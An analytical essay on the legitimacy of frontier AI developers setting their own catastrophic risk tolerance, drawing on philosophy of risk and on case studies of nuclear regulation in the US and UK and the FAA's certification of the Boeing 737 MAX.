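# Who may decide how much catastrophic AI risk the public bears

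## What it means to decide that a risk is acceptable, and who may decide it

Acceptable risk, also called risk tolerance, is the level of risk that a decision-maker treats as permissible, given the benefits of an activity and the cost of making it safer. Public regulators set that level for nuclear plants and aircraft, but frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, still largely set it themselves for their models. They judge what chance of catastrophe is low enough to start a training run or release a model. The people exposed to that chance did not choose the developers and cannot remove them.

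In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at the developer Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Axios noted that almost nobody would tolerate such odds from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. Most argument about figures like Hubinger's concerns whether they are right, but even an accurate estimate would not by itself give a company the right to impose the risk. Similarly, a surgeon who knows that an operation kills one patient in a hundred still may not operate on a patient who refuses.

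### The terms

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the combination of the likelihood and the severity of harm. For example, the risk from a dam above a town of 500 people combines the chance that it bursts in a given year, say 1 in 1,000, with the harm the flood would do to the town.

A risk threshold is a stated probability and severity of harm above which an activity must stop or change. British nuclear regulators, for instance, call a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable if it exceeds 1 in 10,000 per plant-year. A capability threshold is a stated ability of an AI model that triggers extra safeguards. For example, a company might require tighter security once a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Developers use capability thresholds in place of direct estimates of risk, which are still unreliable.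 Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies keep relying mainly on capability thresholds for now, but use risk thresholds to help set them. A developer that names a capability without naming a probability of harm has still accepted some unstated level of risk.

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the largest scale, such as mass deaths or a lasting loss of human control over AI. One example is the chance that a model helps terrorists start a pandemic. Laws and companies set different thresholds for what counts as catastrophic, so anyone using the term needs to say which definition they mean.

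Absolute risk is the total risk that a model poses, and marginal risk is the part it adds to the risk that other developers' models already pose. If a new model would give an attacker a 3 percent chance of success, and rival models already give the same attacker a 2 percent chance, the absolute risk is 3 percent and the marginal risk is one percentage point. When every developer considers only marginal risk, each can approve a small increase without anyone approving the total risk.

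### Estimating a risk and accepting it

How likely a harm is and how bad it would be are factual questions, even when the answers are uncertain, but whether the risk is worth bearing is a value judgment.

Suppose a developer and its critics agree that releasing a model would raise the chance of a biological attack by 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000, and that the attack would kill a million people. The expected toll is 0.0001 × 1,000,000 = 100 deaths. Suppose they also agree that the model would speed up medical research enough to save 300 lives. If new evidence put the added chance at 0.1 percentage points, the expected toll would rise to 1,000 deaths and outweigh the lives saved. But no further evidence can settle whether saving 300 patients justifies a small chance of killing a million other people. William Saunders, who wrote *Principles for the AGI Race* after three years at OpenAI,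 suggests there that benefits of perhaps ten times the costs could justify a serious risk to others, provided that the calculation is not itself wrong by a factor of ten. The original example offers only three times the expected costs, which would fall short of that margin, but someone else could agree with every number and accept a smaller one.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, describes a similar choice on a smaller scale. Gas is leaking in a chemical factory. The only available repairman can stop the leak, but he would then have a 90 percent chance of dying in an explosion. The alternative is to vent the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. Expected deaths are 0.9 if the repairman goes in and 10 if the gas is vented, so anyone who wants to minimise expected deaths must send him. Hansson holds that a rational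 person may refuse to send him, because it would be unfair to expose one person to so much danger.

Hansson also explains when counting expected deaths makes sense. If compulsory seat belts lower a region's expected road deaths from 400 a year to 300, about 100 more people a year will actually survive, because chance evens out over many accidents. It does not even out for a single rare event, and Hansson names nuclear war and major ecological threats to human life as harms so extreme that no series of other decisions could balance them. An AI catastrophe on the scale Hubinger has in mind would be another. The usual argument for deciding by expected deaths does not apply to such harms, even if the estimate is sound.

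In practice, it is hard to separate facts from values when judging risk. *Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1980), a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, compared three ways of deciding: trusting the judgment of technical experts, searching past decisions for precedents, and calculating the best choice by formal analysis. It found that none of them is value-free and that no single number expresses acceptable risk for a society, since people choose between whole options, with their benefits and alternatives. Each method also tends to serve particular interests, so choosing one sends "a distinct message about who should rule". The way an analyst frames the problem tends to serve particular interests too. For example, a developer that models attacks by lone amateurs but leaves out attacks by well-funded groups has lowered its risk estimate before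 anyone asks whether the risk is acceptable.

### Imposed risk and chosen risk

Imposed risk is risk that some people choose and others bear. A family living beside a chemical plant bears this kind of risk and may get little in return, whereas a mountaineer chooses the risk of a fall.

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer acceptable levels of risk from the historical record. Starr reasoned that society had balanced technological benefits against accidental deaths by trial, error and correction, so statistics on past activities should reveal that balance. Starr looked at involuntary activities separately and hypothesised that people demand stricter standards for risks they have not chosen. The psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein questioned this hypothesis in a 1980 study, which *Facts and Fears* (2009)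 summarises.

That disagreement is about what people do tolerate, and a town may tolerate a polluting factory only because it has no way to close it. Hansson therefore distinguishes accepted risks from acceptable ones. He starts from the moral claim that everyone has a prima facie right not to be exposed to a risk of harm through the actions of others. Such a right holds unless something overrides it, so we still need to determine what does.

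A right against being exposed to risk must have exceptions, because without them it would forbid nearly everything. Every driver slightly raises the chance that a stranger dies, and anyone who heats a house with coal adds to the neighbours' health risks. If each exposed person held a veto, Hansson writes, people would block one another in "a society of stalemates". In *Risk and Rights*, Klaus Steigleder finds a right against risk plausible at first glance but concedes that a right against all such risks has "entirely implausible consequences". In *Risk Within Reason*, the economists Richard Zeckhauser and Kip Viscusi argue that society gives too much weight to improbable but vivid dangers, and to new technologies whose risks are hard to estimate, while it neglects cars and diet. They also expect overspending on safety when the people who bear a risk do not share the cost of reducing it. Both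 concerns are serious for anyone who wants the public to set limits for AI.

Hansson proposes an exception that permits driving but not every risk. A rule requiring only that total benefits exceed total risks would let a firm endanger one person to enrich another. But requiring that each person gain from each risk would rule out driving, because a pedestrian gains nothing from a stranger's trip. Hansson instead justifies driving by reciprocity. People who let others drive may drive themselves, and over many such exchanges of risk and benefit nearly everyone is better off. Hansson also requires the system to be fair, since it could put most of the danger on a lower class and still leave its members slightly better off than they would be outside society. The resulting rule allows exposing a person to risk only within "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage".

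Fischhoff (1994), in an article also titled *Acceptable Risk*, proposes a stricter standard, under which a technology's benefits must outweigh its risks for every member of society. Fischhoff objects to the kind of cost-benefit analysis in which a project passes if the winners could compensate the losers, even if they never do.

Reciprocity is a much weaker justification for catastrophic AI risk than for the risks of driving. Hardly anyone exposed to a frontier developer's decisions can impose a comparable risk in return, and no later exchange can compensate people killed in a catastrophe. A developer can reply that everyone stands to gain from new medicines and cheaper services. If those gains are large and widely shared, Hansson's rule could permit some risk. But the developer would then be judging what is to other people's advantage while its own interests are also at stake.

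### When a decision is legitimate

Legitimacy is the right to make a decision that binds or endangers others, which is different from making the decision well. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, distinguish normative legitimacy, which an institution has if it has the right to rule, from sociological legitimacy, which it has if people widely believe it has that right. A well-liked company could have sociological legitimacy without normative legitimacy.

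Buchanan, a philosopher, and Keohane, a political scientist, wrote about bodies such as the World Trade Organization, which make rules across borders although no world electorate exists to vote on them. They argue that such a body needs the continuing consent of democratic states and must not persist in serious injustice. Its legitimacy comes into doubt if a feasible alternative would bring significantly greater benefits or if its conduct departs badly from its professed aims. It must also release enough information for outsiders to check whether it meets these standards. Outsiders must be able to dispute the terms of its accountability too, because accountability to the wrong people can entrench a fault. They observe that the World Bank was long highly accountable, but to its biggest donors. A developer that answers to its investors is accountable in a similarly one-sided way.

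A frontier developer issues no rules to the public, so a standard for rulers may not apply to it. The philosopher Seth Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, starts from power rather than from the state. Lazar argues that new or newly intense power relations must generally meet standards of procedural legitimacy, which concern how the holder uses the power, and of proper authority, which concern who may hold it. Reasonably competent members of the community must also be able to tell that the power meets these standards. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Algorithms and the justification of power* explains that, on Lazar's account, a good purpose is not enough to justify power. Lazar looks for principles that do not depend on what kind of body holds the power.

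Lazar writes about computational systems that give some people power over others. Endangering people differs from governing them, but in both cases the people affected cannot leave. Linnet Taylor argues that where people can no longer disengage from technology firms, society may need to hold those firms to public-sector standards. Catastrophic risk fits that description better than most of what technology firms do, because a person who declines to use a chatbot can still be harmed by a pandemic that someone else started with its help.

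### Five tests

Five questions follow from this literature. They apply to a regulator or a legislature as much as to a company.

1. Did the people exposed, or their representatives, authorise the decider? Hansson's right belongs to individuals, yet Fischhoff concedes that nobody can interview everyone whom a technology endangers. Representatives therefore have to stand in for personal consent. Koessler and colleagues, who urge companies to experiment with risk thresholds, still call regulators "the most legitimate actors" to define them.

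2. Is the decider competent? Buchanan and Keohane hold that an institution weakens its claim to rule when it cannot perform the functions that justify its existence. An elected government that cannot tell a dangerous model from a harmless one has authority and may still use it badly.

3. Does the decider profit from a looser limit? Companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable once they have estimated it, Koessler and colleagues warn. Fixing the threshold in advance removes that temptation but strengthens another, to produce a low estimate. Saunders would never leave a high-risk decision only to people with vast money or power at stake, and doubts that even those who have worked hard to make a system safe can think critically about its dangers.

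4. Does the decider give public reasons? Without them outsiders can check neither the estimate nor the judgment that followed. Buchanan and Keohane compare an institution that withholds such information to a used-car seller who will not let a mechanic look at the car: the buyer may fairly suspect the worst.

5. Can the people exposed contest or reverse the decision? Information achieves little unless someone can attach a cost to a bad decision. Where the harm would be irreversible, the chance to object has to come before the training run or the release, since a lawsuit or an election afterwards may come too late.

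Buchanan and Keohane hold that an institution has a stronger claim to legitimacy the more of their substantive criteria it satisfies, and the more fully it satisfies them. They allow that an institution that fails one or two could still be legitimate if no feasible alternative exists, doing without it would be grim enough, and it has the resources and the will to correct what it lacks. A frontier developer might invoke this exception where no public authority can yet judge its models. If it lacked public authorisation, it would then have to help create a body that could grant or refuse that authorisation.

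## Nuclear power: regulators set the tolerance in public

Public agencies, not the companies that run nuclear power stations, decide how much danger the stations' neighbours must live with. This arrangement is common in safety-critical industries. Aviation regulators set the safety standard for aircraft, and Britain's safety regulator holds every large industrial plant to the same upper limit on risk to the public. Yet for decades nuclear regulators licensed reactors without stating what level of risk they were accepting. The United States and Britain adopted published figures only in the 1980s, the Americans after an accident and the British after a public inquiry.

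### The American regulator before it had a number

In the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, Congress called for "adequate protection" of public health and safety but left the Atomic Energy Commission to define the phrase. The commission was also responsible for promoting nuclear power, so it had a reason to want reactors built when it judged whether they were safe enough. Congress broke up the commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, giving research and development to one new agency and licensing to another, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC later wrote that the act had given it "only one mission", which was safety.

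The break-up removed the conflict of roles but did not settle how safe a reactor had to be. Regulators had relied on cautious assumptions and several layers of protection. Until 1975 they had no method for calculating the risk from a whole reactor, according to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history the NRC published in 2025. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission's staff proposed that a serious accident should happen less than once in a million reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). In 1976 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an expert panel that advises the regulator, suggested the same frequency to Congress for an accident about as harmful as the crash of a mid-sized airliner.

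In March 1979, a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A presidential commission and the NRC's special inquiry recommended that the agency explain its safety philosophy better, and it promised an explicit policy.

The advisory committee wrote the first trial goals in October 1980. It treated choosing the limits as a mainly social and political task, and estimating the risk as a separate technical one. In 1981 the agency held two workshops, in Palo Alto and Harpers Ferry, where people from industry, public interest groups and universities discussed the options. The agency published a draft policy for public comment in February 1982, revised it in 1983 and then tried it for two years. During the trial the staff could not use the goals to license plants, and nobody could litigate them in the agency's hearings. The staff compared a few past decisions with the goals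 and found them generally consistent, although the result depended on how they treated uncertainty. The commissioners issued the final policy in August 1986.

### What the 0.1 percent goals compare

The policy has two goals in words. Nuclear plants should add no significant risk to any individual's life and health. Their risks to society should also be comparable to or lower than those of competing ways to generate electricity, and should not add significantly to society's other risks. Two numerical objectives show whether plants meet these goals:

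- For an average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of prompt death from all the other accidents that Americans generally face.
- For people within 10 miles, the risk of dying from cancer because of the plant should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of dying from cancer from all other causes.

An industry method that the NRC endorsed in 2020 converts these objectives into yearly limits of 1 in 2 million for prompt death and 1 in 500,000 for death from cancer. These limits are a thousandth of the background risks, which are therefore about 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 500.

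Both objectives compare a reactor's risk with the risks its neighbours already face, and neither depends on how much those neighbours gain from the electricity. The commissioners predicted that at 0.1 percent, people living or working near a plant would have no special concern about it, but those people had not agreed to the risk. The risks they already face include some that people partly choose, such as driving.

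Both objectives measure an average risk per person, so they don't depend on how many people are at risk. A plant beside a city could meet them on the same terms as one in open country, although the agency separately favours sites with few people nearby.

### Whether the goals were binding, and who shaped them

No plant had to meet the goals to get a licence. In *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, the NRC's executive director, Travers (2001), reminded the commissioners that the 1986 policy "was not a regulation", though it had influenced the agency's guidelines for requiring upgrades to existing plants. According to NRC (1998), the commissioners had told their staff in 1990 to use the goals to define "how safe is safe enough", but had ruled that the estimates were too uncertain for the numerical objectives to serve as licensing standards. The NRC still judged "adequate protection"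 plant by plant under the ordinary regulations, and the staff used the goals to assess whether those regulations were strict enough.

The goals matter most when the staff want an upgrade that goes beyond adequate protection. The staff must first show that the upgrade would make the public substantially safer, and then weigh its cost. Under the NRC's 1995 guidelines, an upgrade clearly passes the first test if it lowers the yearly chance of core damage by 1 in 10,000 or more. But the goals did not force the industry to change much, because a sample of plant risk studies had shown by 1990 that the plants studied already did better than the health objectives.

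Industry took part from the start. In 1981 the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, proposed limiting the most exposed neighbour's risk of death to 1 in 100,000 a year. It also proposed that plants make safety improvements costing up to $100 per man-rem avoided, a man-rem being a unit of total radiation dose across everyone exposed. The Commission was stricter on both points. Its draft set the figure at $1,000, and its two health objectives together allow about a quarter of the Forum's yearly risk, though for an average neighbour rather than the most exposed one.

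On other points the Commission ended up closer to the industry's position. The Forum had opposed using risk calculations as a licensing condition for individual plants, and the Commission came to the same view. After the public comments on the 1982 draft, the Commission also dropped the aim of making risks to society "as low as reasonably achievable". Industry was one of several groups that commented, so it is uncertain how much it influenced that change.

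The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) influenced the goals mainly through people. The advisory committee that drafted the first goals had served the AEC before it served the NRC, and Nunzio Palladino, the NRC chairman who brought the commissioners to agreement in 1986, was a former member of that committee. The final policy also proposed that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, a frequency the AEC's staff had suggested in 1973 for a differently defined accident.

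### Britain: an inquiry asks the regulator for its reasons

Britain's figures came out of a planning dispute. The state electricity utility wanted to build a new type of reactor, Sizewell B, on the Suffolk coast, and Sir Frank Layfield chaired the public inquiry. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the nuclear inspectorate's parent body, later recounted that Layfield noticed the utility and the inspectorate were using different safety criteria, and that he wanted both sets re-examined to remove avoidable inconsistencies.

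Layfield's 1986 report recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk so that the public, experts and Parliament could respond to them. HSE then published *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* in 1988 and revised it in 1992. The document quotes Layfield's principle that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk". HSE recalled that, until then, many people had regarded industrial risk as a matter for experts, some of whom openly argued that public discussion would only provoke objections.

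Few people responded to the invitation to comment. In July 1988 the energy secretary told Parliament that 24 organisations and individuals had sent comments (Hansard, 1988). A second public inquiry, into a proposed reactor at Hinkley Point, had more effect. Michael Barnes, who led it, examined HSE's reasoning and proposed a limit ten times stricter for people living near the plant. HSE kept its limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for large industrial plants in general, but in 1992 it adopted Barnes's 1 in 100,000 as the benchmark for new nuclear stations.

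### An upper limit, a lower limit and a duty in between

HSE distinguishes a tolerable risk from an acceptable one. People tolerate a risk when they live with it for some benefit, trusting that someone is controlling it and will reduce it further where possible. They accept a risk when they are willing to take it more or less as it is. This sense of "acceptable" is narrower than usual. The two limits divide risks to the public into three bands.

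| Yearly risk of death to a member of the public | What follows |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 10,000 | Intolerable. The activity must become safer or stop, except in extraordinary circumstances. |
| Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1 million | Tolerable, provided the operator has made the risk as low as reasonably practicable. |
| Below 1 in 1 million | Broadly acceptable. The regulator does not usually ask for more. |

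The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 makes the duty in the middle band a legal one. An operator must pay for a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose a second cooling pump would cost £2 million and prevent expected harm worth £1 million. The pump would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but a regulator could still demand it, especially at a plant close to the upper limit. Britain therefore kept the pressure to reduce risk further, which the Americans had removed from their goals.

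HSE found that a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 1,000 was the most that any substantial group of British workers ordinarily accepted, and made that the upper limit for workers. For the public, who cannot choose whether to be exposed, it divided the figure by ten. No calculation produced that factor, though the resulting limit happened to match the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. This approach is close to Starr's method of reading acceptable risk from the historical record, and Hansson's objection applies to it, since a roofer may accept a dangerous job because no better one is available.

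HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people*, published in 2001, extended the scheme to other hazards and gave an ethical reason for the upper limit. It starts from the premise that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection, so a risk above the limit is unacceptable whatever the benefits. HSE called its figures guidelines rather than rigid benchmarks, and conceded that the upper limits "rarely bite", because most industries do much better and public concern about a hazard often determines whether it is acceptable before the limit applies.

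### One event, two measures

A limit on each person's risk can miss a disaster that kills many people at once, so HSE proposed a separate guideline for such disasters in 2001. Under this guideline, the risk of an accident at a single major industrial site killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE derived this limit from a political decision about Canvey Island, a cluster of industrial plants on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger to local people, and ministers judged the risk just tolerable once the operators had made improvements.

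Suppose that an industrial site in a country of 68 million people has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing an accident that kills one million of them, and that everyone is equally likely to be among the dead. Each person's yearly risk is

1/1,000 × 1,000,000/68,000,000 = 1/68,000.

That is well inside Britain's tolerable band, so by this measure the site could keep running as long as its operator had taken every reasonably practicable precaution. But the accident's yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 is five times what the guideline allows for an accident that kills 50 people, and this one would kill a million, 20,000 times as many. If the permitted frequency fell in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit would be 1 in 100 million a year, and the site's risk would be 100,000 times that.

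The result depends on the measure used. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year, a fifth of the roughly 5,000 that HSE attributed to British traffic in 1992. The American objective for prompt deaths is stricter than the British limit, and a risk of 1 in 68,000 would be about 29 times that objective.

The choice of measure is a value judgment about how society should count deaths. Facts about the site cannot settle it, and it belongs to the public. HSE warned that its guideline for multiple deaths applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not suit a burst dam or a crush in a stadium. It also held that society regards some consequences as too extreme to risk, however unlikely they are. In Britain, ministers made part of that judgment when they ruled on Canvey Island. In the United States, the advisory committee had proposed giving extra weight to rare accidents with many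 early deaths, but the commissioners settled on two averages per person. An AI developer that reported only the risk to each individual could present a catastrophe like the one in this example as tolerable.

### The five tests

Statutes gave both agencies their authority, but neither legislature set the numbers. Five presidential appointees approved the American goals. In Britain, HSE proposed the limits under a supervising commission that included members representing employers, employees, local authorities and the public. HSE saw its role as describing the risks and enforcing the safeguards, and left it to Parliament and the public to weigh those risks against the benefits of nuclear power.

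Both agencies had the competence to inspect a reactor and refuse it a licence, but their risk estimates were rough. HSE warned readers not to take a calculated chance of 1 in a million literally. It judged that human error and similar factors might make a large release up to ten times as likely as the engineering calculations implied. According to the NRC history, the American staff tried for years to define the "large release" in their own policy and gave up in 1993. Because of this uncertainty, the American regulator kept the numbers out of licensing, but both states still published a limit. The 1983 version of the American goals excluded sabotage because the agency saw no basis for measuring its likelihood. Anyone estimating how often people will misuse an AI model faces the same difficulty.

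Neither regulator earns more when it approves a reactor. British industry helps to nominate the supervising commission, but the law barred that commission from telling HSE how to decide a particular licence. Governments that want more power stations can also press for a looser limit. In November 2025 a British taskforce called for urgent reform of nuclear regulation. The government is adopting all its recommendations, expects to finish by the end of 2027 and hopes to make new stations cheaper and quicker to build, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation*. Ministers also issued nine principles for applying the duty to reduce risk, as the law firm Burges Salmon's *Unlocking the future* (2025) reported. These nine principles may change what operators must do in practice even if the published limits stay the same. HSE had said in June 2025 that it did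 not intend to change the principles of its tolerability framework.

Both agencies did best at giving their reasons in public. They published their figures, the comparisons behind them and the main uncertainties, and HSE also published every comment it received. Anyone who thinks 0.1 percent is too high, or that a factor of ten is too small, can see the reasoning they would need to dispute.

Disputes over a figure have only occasionally changed it. Barnes's inquiry gave Britain a stricter benchmark for new stations. In the United States, NRC staff pointed out in 1997 that the safety goals did not cover land contamination, which Chernobyl had shown could be a major consequence of an accident. The staff later proposed adding a statement about environmental harm, but in 2001 the commissioners declined to issue a revised policy. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, the staff offered to explore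 a separate policy on property damage, but the commissioners chose to update their cost-benefit guidance instead. When the NRC published its history in August 2025, the safety goals still had their 1986 wording.

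## Aircraft: the regulator sets the standard and the maker certifies

The American nuclear regulator published safety goals but did not use them in licensing. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) goes further by barring a new airliner model from service until its maker has shown that it meets the FAA's limit on catastrophic failures. But the FAA lets the maker's employees do much of the checking. The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX under this arrangement in March 2017. By March 2019, two of the aircraft had crashed, killing 346 people.

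### One in a billion

US rules require any failure that would stop an airliner from flying on and landing safely to be "extremely improbable". The FAA (2024) defines this in its regulations as not expected to happen during the whole operational life of all aircraft of that type. Engineers usually put the limit at about one in a billion per flight hour.

The International Federation of Airworthiness explains how regulators arrived at that number. They wanted fewer than one accident per 10 million flight hours from failures of an aircraft's systems, and assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could cause a fatal accident. Each failure's share is therefore

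1/10,000,000 ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000 per hour.

Suppose 4,800 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, or 432 million hours in all. If one of these failures is exactly at the limit, it is expected to happen 0.43 times in those hours, so it will probably never happen. But if all 100 failures were exactly at the limit, about 43 accidents would be expected in total, so the standard allows some crashes.

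The standard allows less serious failures to happen more often. An engineer first classifies a failure by its effects, then shows that it is rare enough for its class. A milder classification therefore sets a looser limit and requires less proof.

### Company staff who act for the regulator

Under delegated certification, a regulator lets the regulated company check compliance on its behalf. The FAA's version, Organization Designation Authorization, lets Boeing employees called authorized representatives judge whether a design meets FAA rules. Boeing pays these representatives, although they act for the FAA. The FAA office that supervised them had 42 employees for 1,500 representatives, according to The Nation Thailand's *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds*.

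Boeing surveyed its representatives in 2016, while they were working on the MAX. Of those who replied, 39 percent perceived "undue pressure" and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. These figures appear in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation.

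### How Boeing classified the flight-control system

The Boeing 737 MAX was an update of a 1967 design. Its new, larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically pushed the nose down in certain conditions. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor wrongly showed the nose too high, MCAS could push a normally flying aircraft into a dive.

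The severity of such a failure depended on how quickly pilots reacted. FAA guidance assumed they would react within four seconds. In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to react and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in at least six internal documents, but the House committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA.

In June 2013, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. According to their minutes, calling it a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". An authorized representative also agreed. Boeing also had a financial reason to avoid extra training. It had promised Southwest Airlines, which had ordered 200 aircraft, a discount of at least $1 million on each one if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving to the MAX.

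In March 2016, Boeing more than quadrupled how far MCAS could move the tail surface that tilts the aircraft. Boeing still assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction within four seconds, so it gave MCAS a less critical safety rating, which exempted it from more complex assessments. Insurance Journal (2020) reported this from a timeline by the transport department's inspector general. A revised hazard assessment that year classed the failure as catastrophic if a pilot took more than 10 seconds to react. But Boeing did not redo its analyses of what would happen if one or more components failed.

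A separate Boeing analysis had rated a failure of the sensor as potentially catastrophic but acceptable because it was so unlikely. Boeing treated the analysis as an internal document, so the FAA neither received it nor had to review it, according to The Columbian.

Within hours of approving the more powerful design, Boeing asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. Courthouse News reported that FAA flight-test staff knew about it, but that the certification engineers told the inspector general they themselves had not.

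Boeing's representatives had noticed some of the dangers. In 2015 one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and in 2016 one raised concerns about faulty readings after a test flight. Boeing colleagues discounted the 2016 concerns, which did not reach the FAA. At least four representatives knew about the 10-second test. The House committee noted that not all of these omissions broke FAA rules.

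### The first crash and the FAA's estimate

On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Nine days later the FAA sent airlines an emergency directive on how pilots should respond to such a fault, after deleting a reference to MCAS from the draft.

In December, FAA staff estimated that if Boeing did not fix the software, the fleet would have about 15 more crashes over its 30-year life, killing more than 2,900 people, even with the directive in force. The Columbian reports that the exact figure was 15.4 and that the FAA must issue at least a directive for anything above 0.02. The estimate was 770 times that threshold, but the FAA had already issued the directive, and it let the MAX keep flying.

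The FAA expected a fix by July 2019, so the decision is easier to understand over that shorter period. If the 15.4 crashes were spread evenly over 4,800 aircraft and 30 years, there would be one every 9,400 aircraft-years. About 400 aircraft flying for seven months would add up to some 230 aircraft-years, so the chance of another crash before the fix would have been roughly 1 in 40.

That figure depends on the FAA's assumption that only one pilot in 100 would fail to react properly. The House committee describes three flights on which a false reading triggered MCAS, and two of them crashed. On the other, the day before the Lion Air crash, an extra pilot travelling in the cockpit worked out what to do. Three flights are too few to establish a failure rate, but if pilots failed two times in three, the same calculation would predict between one and two crashes before July. Robert Jones, a former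 FAA engineer who had made similar estimates, told The Columbian that the method "takes something that's really qualitative and makes it look quantitative."

On March 10, 2019, another faulty sensor triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and all 157 people on board died. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and others had done so. ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing’s 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights* cites industry estimates that the aircraft had by then suffered about two catastrophic accidents per million flights. If flights averaged two hours, that is one accident per million flight hours, a thousand times the limit for a single catastrophic failure.

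Passengers had no chance to judge the risk themselves. Peter DeFazio, the House committee's chair, disclosed the FAA's estimate at a hearing in December 2019. Aerospace America reported that Steve Dickson, who led the FAA by then, defended the decision not to ground the aircraft and said the agency had believed the directive was sufficient. The FAA's head of safety, Ali Bahrami, told the committee's staff that "Pilots are part of the system" and said he did not know the details of the estimate.

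Delegation alone cannot explain this second failure. FAA staff had set the threshold and made the estimate, and the FAA itself decided to keep the aircraft flying. But the staff shared Boeing's confidence that pilots would cope.

### The reforms and what followed

Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the certification had complied with the rules. In a 2021 audit, the inspector general's office at the Department of Transportation agreed that they had followed the established process. It also found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that the certification system did not make Boeing's representatives independent enough.

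The House committee's Democratic staff concluded that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months, the regulatory system was "fundamentally flawed". The committee's leading Republicans said that the FAA had followed its process but that the agency and Boeing had to re-evaluate their assumptions, according to Air Freight News' *Ranking members Graves & Graves statement* (2020).

Congress kept delegation but restricted it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The act requires makers to give the FAA safety-critical information, including details of systems that can change an aircraft's path without a command from the pilot. The FAA must check the assumptions about how people will react to a critical design feature before it delegates the review of that feature. It must also approve each of the makers' employees who act on its behalf, and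 managers who interfere with those employees face civil penalties.

An expert panel set up under the act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the management of its representatives, making retaliation against them harder but still possible, for example through decisions about pay.

The FAA also took back a separate task, issuing the final certificate for each finished aircraft. It stopped letting Boeing do this for the MAX in 2019 and for the larger 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it began letting Boeing issue the certificates again, in alternate weeks with FAA inspectors. It had already renewed Boeing's overall authorization for three years from June 2025. In June 2026, two of the 14 recommendations in the inspector general's 2021 audit were still open. One was to update the rule on adding new technology to old designs, as Boeing had done with MCAS.

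### The case for delegation

Boeing's engineers know their aircraft better than any government inspector can. To replace 1,500 representatives, the FAA would have to recruit people with the same skills, probably from the same companies. It already struggles with "limited engineering resources", according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021). Inspectors who tried to check everything might also have less time for the few systems that matter most.

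Supporters of delegation can also point to the safety record. Flying became much safer in the two decades before the MAX, while the FAA relied heavily on delegation, and even the House committee called the two MAX crashes extraordinary because flying had become so safe. Delegation is therefore compatible with very safe flying, but it may not have caused the improvement, since engines, training and accident investigation improved over the same period.

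Aviation regulators and manufacturers can also correct their mistakes. Airliners make millions of flights, so a risk estimate that is wrong by a factor of a thousand soon shows up in the accident record. It took two crashes to expose the error with the MAX. An error about the risk of a catastrophe that kills millions of people might not be discovered until it was too late to correct.

### Three powers that can be separated

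In the MAX case, the FAA set the limit for catastrophic failures and Boeing estimated the risk. The FAA was formally responsible for verifying the estimate, but Boeing employees did much of that work. Once Boeing had classified an MCAS failure as less than catastrophic, the one-in-a-billion limit no longer applied to it, so Boeing did not need a looser limit. A fixed threshold gives a developer a reason to produce a low estimate, as Koessler and colleagues warned about AI companies.

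*Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, describes a similar division of powers in the food and medicines industries, where governments commonly set the limit, companies must show that they meet it, and public or independent inspectors check. By contrast, a frontier developer that writes its own safety framework, tests its own model and judges the results holds all three powers.

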